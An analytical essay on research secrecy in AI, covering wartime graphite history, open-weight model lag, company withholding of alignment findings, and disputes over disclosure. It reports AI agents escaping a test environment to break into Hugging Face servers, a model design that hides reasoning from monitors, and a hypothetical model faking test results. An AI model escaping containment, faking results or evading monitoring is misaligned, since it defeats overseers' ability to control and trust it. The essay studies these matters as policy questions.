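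Physicists did adopt self-censorship in 1940, and one result they withheld that spring became a favourite example of successful secrecy. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. George Pegram, a senior colleague, urged them not to publish the measurement, and they agreed.

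In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite for himself and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. According to the traditional account in *Piles of piles* (2020), the Germans then dropped graphite as a moderator and had to rely on heavy water from Norway, which Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted. On this account, a single unpublished number may have helped keep the Nazis from building a reactor.

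Historians have become more doubtful. After the war, Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues increasingly blamed Bothe for a faulty experiment, but the historian Mark Walker warned against taking Heisenberg's word for it. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculated the wartime measurements using modern physics and found that both sides' results were off by about 20% because they had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons.

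Bothe's corrected measurement put his graphite's neutron absorption at 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American grades and 3.2 for pure carbon. The German material contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons. The best American graphite was made from unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's leading manufacturer had also imported American coke, but those imports stopped in January 1940. Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was right about the graphite Germany could produce, even though he was wrong about carbon.

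German scientists also came close to the American answer on their own. Within months of Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in the German graphite. Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had known this and used a better value for scattering, he would have put pure carbon at 5.0 millibarns, close to the 4.9 the Americans were using. Bothe apparently never heard about Hanle's result directly.

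The Americans' silence may still have had some effect. If they had published their figure, the Germans would have known to look for purer graphite, and a Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount in 1940. But a reactor needed hundreds of tons. The Germans probably lacked material more than information, so even a lead time of several years would have gained them little. In the simple estimate, *L* was large but *s* was close to zero. Many capability ideas may likewise be of little use to anyone without the chips to use them.

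### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Nobody can directly observe the lead time of a typical AI idea, but people measure how long one group of developers takes to match another. One such comparison is between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, such as OpenAI's best, whose developers keep the weights private. For each major open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests.

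On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most earlier flagship models started out two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, started out 71 days behind in 2024.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers of open models may be training them to do well on the public tests, which would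 make the models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

The gap of a few months between the leading companies' models and open-weight models suggests that most of what those companies know doesn't stay exclusive for long. If their secret ideas usually took years to rediscover, we would expect the gap to grow steadily as they added new ones. But the gap doesn't show how long any particular idea takes to rediscover. An open-weight developer may catch up by a different route, or may have had the idea all along and lacked the chips to use it. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real delay could be several months longer.

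Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, complicates the comparison further. It lets a developer copy some of the stronger model's abilities without learning how its makers produced them, so it makes the gap in performance smaller than the gap in ideas. If distillation accounts for much of the catching up, rivals could match the scores that an unpublished training method made possible long before they discover the method itself. We can't tell from the gap in test scores alone how much distillation contributes.

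### When AI systems search for ideas

AI systems now propose research ideas, write the code to test them and read the results. This could shorten lead times a lot. If the chance of rediscovery is proportional to search effort, and AI systems multiply that effort by ten, an idea that would have taken 6.6 years to rediscover will take about eight months, and one that would have taken a year will take about five weeks. The systems can also try thousands of dull variations that no researcher would spend a week on, and many overlooked improvements are probably among them.

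Many researchers also consult the same few models. If a researcher got her idea partly by asking a commercial model how to make training cheaper, other people who ask it similar questions will probably get a similar idea, so she has little reason to think she is the only one who has it.

The evidence that AI systems rediscover human ideas is weaker than this suggests. In *IdeaTaste*, the language models' proposals rarely took the same concrete approach as human researchers' papers. If that holds more generally, AI systems will mostly shorten the time before someone else finds an idea that many people were already pursuing. An idea that came from an odd accident in someone's code could take others about as long to find as before. But the study compared the proposals with papers from a single year, so it can't show what the models would have found with more time or the chance to run experiments.

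Having more ideas also doesn't give a company more chips to test them on. Suppose its AI systems produce 1,000 plausible ideas a week and it can try 50 of them in large models. An idea could go untested for months. An outside paper with good evidence for that idea would move it to the front of the queue, so publishing could matter a good deal even though the company already had the idea. Chain of thought had a similar history at OpenAI, where people had discussed it before GPT-3 existed.

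Even if someone else would now find an idea sooner than in the past, disclosing it may be no less harmful, because AI progress is also getting faster. If research goes three times as fast, 60 days of lead time covers as much progress as 180 days did before. A researcher may be right that someone else will find her idea within two months, but two months now covers more progress than it did when GPT-3 users first found chain of thought.

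## Does withholding matter when AI companies have their own secrets?

When MIRI stopped publishing in 2018, AI companies still published much of their research, so a safety researcher who hadn't seen an idea in print could fairly assume that most companies didn't have it. Today the companies that build the most capable models keep many of their methods secret, and many safety researchers work for them. An outsider who notices redundant components in a language model can't tell whether an engineer at one of these companies has already removed similar ones from its models.

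An outsider's decision to withhold an idea still matters unless every AI company already has it. Suppose five companies lead the field, and each has a 50% chance of having found the idea independently. There is a 97% chance that at least one of them has it, but only a 3% chance that all five do. On average, two or three of them would learn something new if it were published. Ideas do spread between companies, often within months. Until then, publishing helps the companies that are behind, and it speeds up the leader only if the leader lacked the idea.

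Some people think everyone is safer if the top AI companies have a large lead. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, argued that secrecy could let leading companies spend more time on safety before others caught up, and that free publication favours the least cautious developers. It acknowledged that this depends on the leaders being relatively responsible, and warned that secrecy could shut out researchers who would have found flaws in the companies' systems.

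### What the companies keep back

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods, such as RLHF, that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. Alignment science tests whether those methods work and whether a model is really aligned. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress.

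A cheaper way to train language models would count as capabilities research. Anthropic put interpretability under alignment science, but a study of how models store facts can also lead to a cheaper way to train them. Anthropic's 2022 paper on induction heads was interpretability research, and it helped Fu and colleagues design the H3 architecture. A rule based on a project's purpose will miss some of the capability ideas that the project produces.

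The rule also covered only publication. Anthropic used its capabilities research to build its own models, so keeping the work private could slow down its competitors but not Anthropic.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's stated motive was sincere. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company interested only in profit would probably have released Claude sooner.

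Critics doubted that this restraint went far enough or would last. A reader who commented on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong post of the statement, had heard from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at it. But the reader thought Claude was ahead of other public models when it came out, and feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing each other to go faster. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a later critic accused Anthropic's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critic said the company then released models it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly admitting that its policy had changed. Releasing a strong model can speed up rivals even if the company publishes nothing about how the model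 works.

Other companies have had mixed motives too. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an early email, quoted by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He called it "totally OK to not share the science", but thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. Some of DeepMind's competitors still publish a good deal. In 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot both explained how they trained their reasoning models.

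Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a method for safety or for profit, since either motive would usually lead it to do the same thing. The motive matters most when safety and profit conflict, as when publishing a safety finding would help everyone but also reveal to competitors how the company trains its models.

### Alignment findings that outsiders may never see

In May 2026 the alignment researcher Daniel Tan wrote in *Notes* that AI companies probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it is too closely related to their secrets about capabilities. He mentioned post-training, the stage when developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from a large amount of text. His one example was an Anthropic post about shaping Claude's motivations. He found it short on detail and thought secrecy might be the reason.

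Suppose a company finds that its model started faking test results after engineers added a certain kind of programming task to its training. Other safety researchers and the company's competitors would both want to know what the tasks were, how the company rewarded the model, and what share of the training the tasks accounted for. If the company reports only that the model faked results, outsiders learn that the problem exists but not how to avoid it.

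Tan offered his suggestion as a guess, and a post with few details is weak evidence for it. The company may have left details out to keep the post readable, or may not have known much more. Better evidence comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. They described work on why it had become harder to monitor the written reasoning of Astra-class models, the first of which, Astra, OpenAI released that autumn. They also wrote that Balesni, while working with other companies on this problem, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. So at least some alignment research at OpenAI contained material the company wanted to protect.

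On the other hand, OpenAI has published a study of how different stages of training affect people's ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Companies can therefore publish some findings about how training affects safety, though it is unclear how much OpenAI left out. "Never" is also probably too strong. If competitors catch up within a year, a finding will be much less useful to them by then, but outside safety researchers may still need it.

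Wasil and colleagues proposed an arrangement that would suit this kind of delay. Companies would store findings in private repositories that record the date, and consider later whether to share them. A board of safety and security staff would review the danger before a company published anything. Because its members would still be employees, the board would do little to stop a company from citing safety when it was really protecting a product.

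If Tan is right, outsiders are also wasting effort. He earlier suggested outsiders could help by showing companies which safety problems matter and which are easier to solve than people think. They can't do this efficiently if the companies already know the answers.

### A design choice that came out through the press

Astra also shows how hard it can be to separate a safety warning from a capability idea. On 1 September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it show less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, explained that the technique saves computing power. The model does some reasoning by running its internal activity through part of the network repeatedly,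 instead of writing the steps in words.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company cared deeply about being able to monitor written reasoning and would give more details of the design later. He and his colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique so that people could still follow the model's reasoning. Kahn found that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

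The article gave those experts a chance to object, but every competitor also learned from it that a leading company had found the method worth using. This is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that people can't monitor, and they denied being the source. If the companies had been close to an agreement, keeping the method quiet for a few more months might have been better, but outsiders would have had to trust them to reach one.

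Telling a regulator would avoid some of this difficulty. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that Pachocki and his co-authors had asked developers in a 2025 paper to measure and report how well people could monitor their models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report this to the AI Office, an EU regulator. This could alert officials without showing competitors the design, although outside researchers couldn't check the report.

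### The 2025 argument about developing AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, thinks AI companies should tell outsiders much more. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected this delay to grow as companies got closer to AGI, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, competition and government interference.

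A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the most powerful AI systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought such a group would probably trust a misaligned system. If the system instead did what the group wanted, the group could use it to seize power.

He had opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race to build AGI. He changed his mind because he decided that competitors would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He pointed out that the Soviet Union learned the Manhattan Project's secrets even though they were kept from Congress.

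Kokotajlo did not want companies to release their models' weights. He proposed that once their systems passed a certain score, they should:

- publish their best internal results on tests of capability
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally
- publish a safety case, which is a detailed argument that the system is safe, and invite criticism of it
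- let employees criticise it in public without asking permission first.

He expected this to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. A commenter replied that it would also help other American companies and developers of open models, who can't spy as well as the Soviet Union did. With the results and access to the models, they could see which research directions worked, raise money more easily, and train on the models' answers. The commenter thought the two of them might disagree mainly about how large this speedup would be.

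A hypothetical company with a six-month lead and 36 people checking its system can do 18 person-years of work before anyone catches up. If disclosure halves the lead, but 10,000 outsiders each spend 5% of their time on the problem, the staff and outsiders together can do 134 person-years in three months. That is over seven times as much work, but there is half as much time for work that must be done in sequence. Outsiders who can only send a model questions can't inspect or retrain it, so their hours are less useful for some kinds of research.

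Someone else replied that the commenter was thinking about one company acting alone, when the proposal could apply to all of them. They argued that investors and people in the industry already roughly knew what was happening, while everyone else, lacking a credible source, could dismiss it as hype. They thought the important question was whether companies would spend more on safety if their American competitors were further behind.

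The original commenter was sympathetic to this but raised another difficulty. Ideally, information would flow from reckless companies to careful ones. But companies that protect their secrets well may also spend more on safety, so forcing everyone to be open could hurt the careful ones most. The commenter also saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce spending on safety by drawing attention to matters such as publicity and jobs.

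Kokotajlo mostly wanted companies to disclose what their systems could do and why they thought them safe, not how they had trained them. This resembles Christiano's distinction between test results and design details, and such disclosures avoid much of the danger. But Astra suggests that a convincing safety case may sometimes have to describe the design as well.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

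Giving outside auditors access to such details is a compromise between publishing them and keeping them inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators wider access.

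Less than three weeks later, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the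 Hugging Face incident. The company gave no details in public.

The researchers described different reasons given by OpenAI. Korbak said he was told, only in conversation, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case apparently did not involve METR. She said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could see because she had once been given access for recruiting. According to Korbak and colleagues, she had asked for that access to be removed, and she reported the mistake within minutes.

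METR declined to comment, and outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an auditor may need the very details that a company's lawyers consider trade secrets. The three wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and asked it to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

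Conjecture's written policy let everybody entrusted with a secret see how the company handled a suspected leak. OpenAI could do something similar by letting an independent reviewer see the evidence. Without that, its remaining staff may become more cautious than the rules require. An auditor with formal access will probably learn less if their contacts are afraid to talk.

### Who can still use the idea

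The table compares who can use an idea under each arrangement.

| What happens to the idea | Who can use it to build AI | Which safety researchers can use it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider keeps it to herself | Companies that found it separately | The outsider, and staff at those companies |
| An outsider tells a trusted group | The same companies, unless the group leaks | The group, and staff at those companies |
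| A company keeps its own finding | That company, and any that found it separately | Their staff |
| A company shows it to an auditor or regulator | The same companies | Their staff, and the auditor or regulator |
| Somebody publishes it | Every company | Everyone |

In 2018, MIRI worried that its results might help people build dangerous AI. That concern still applies to a researcher outside the AI companies, though less strongly. If there is a 50% chance that the leading company already has her idea, the expected harm from speeding that company up is halved. She should be somewhat readier to publish a result that would help alignment research, but she still has to consider the companies that don't have the idea.

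The reason for withholding applies much less to an alignment finding that a company keeps secret to protect its product. The company best placed to use the finding already has it, and secrecy keeps it from outside safety researchers as well as competitors. The company could still argue that its competitors are more reckless, but it would need to show why those competitors in particular shouldn't have the finding.

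A safety researcher at an AI company who follows the usual confidentiality rules will keep a capability idea from the public but may tell her colleagues, who can try it on some of the largest models in the world. To be as cautious as MIRI was, she would have to consider keeping it from her employer too.
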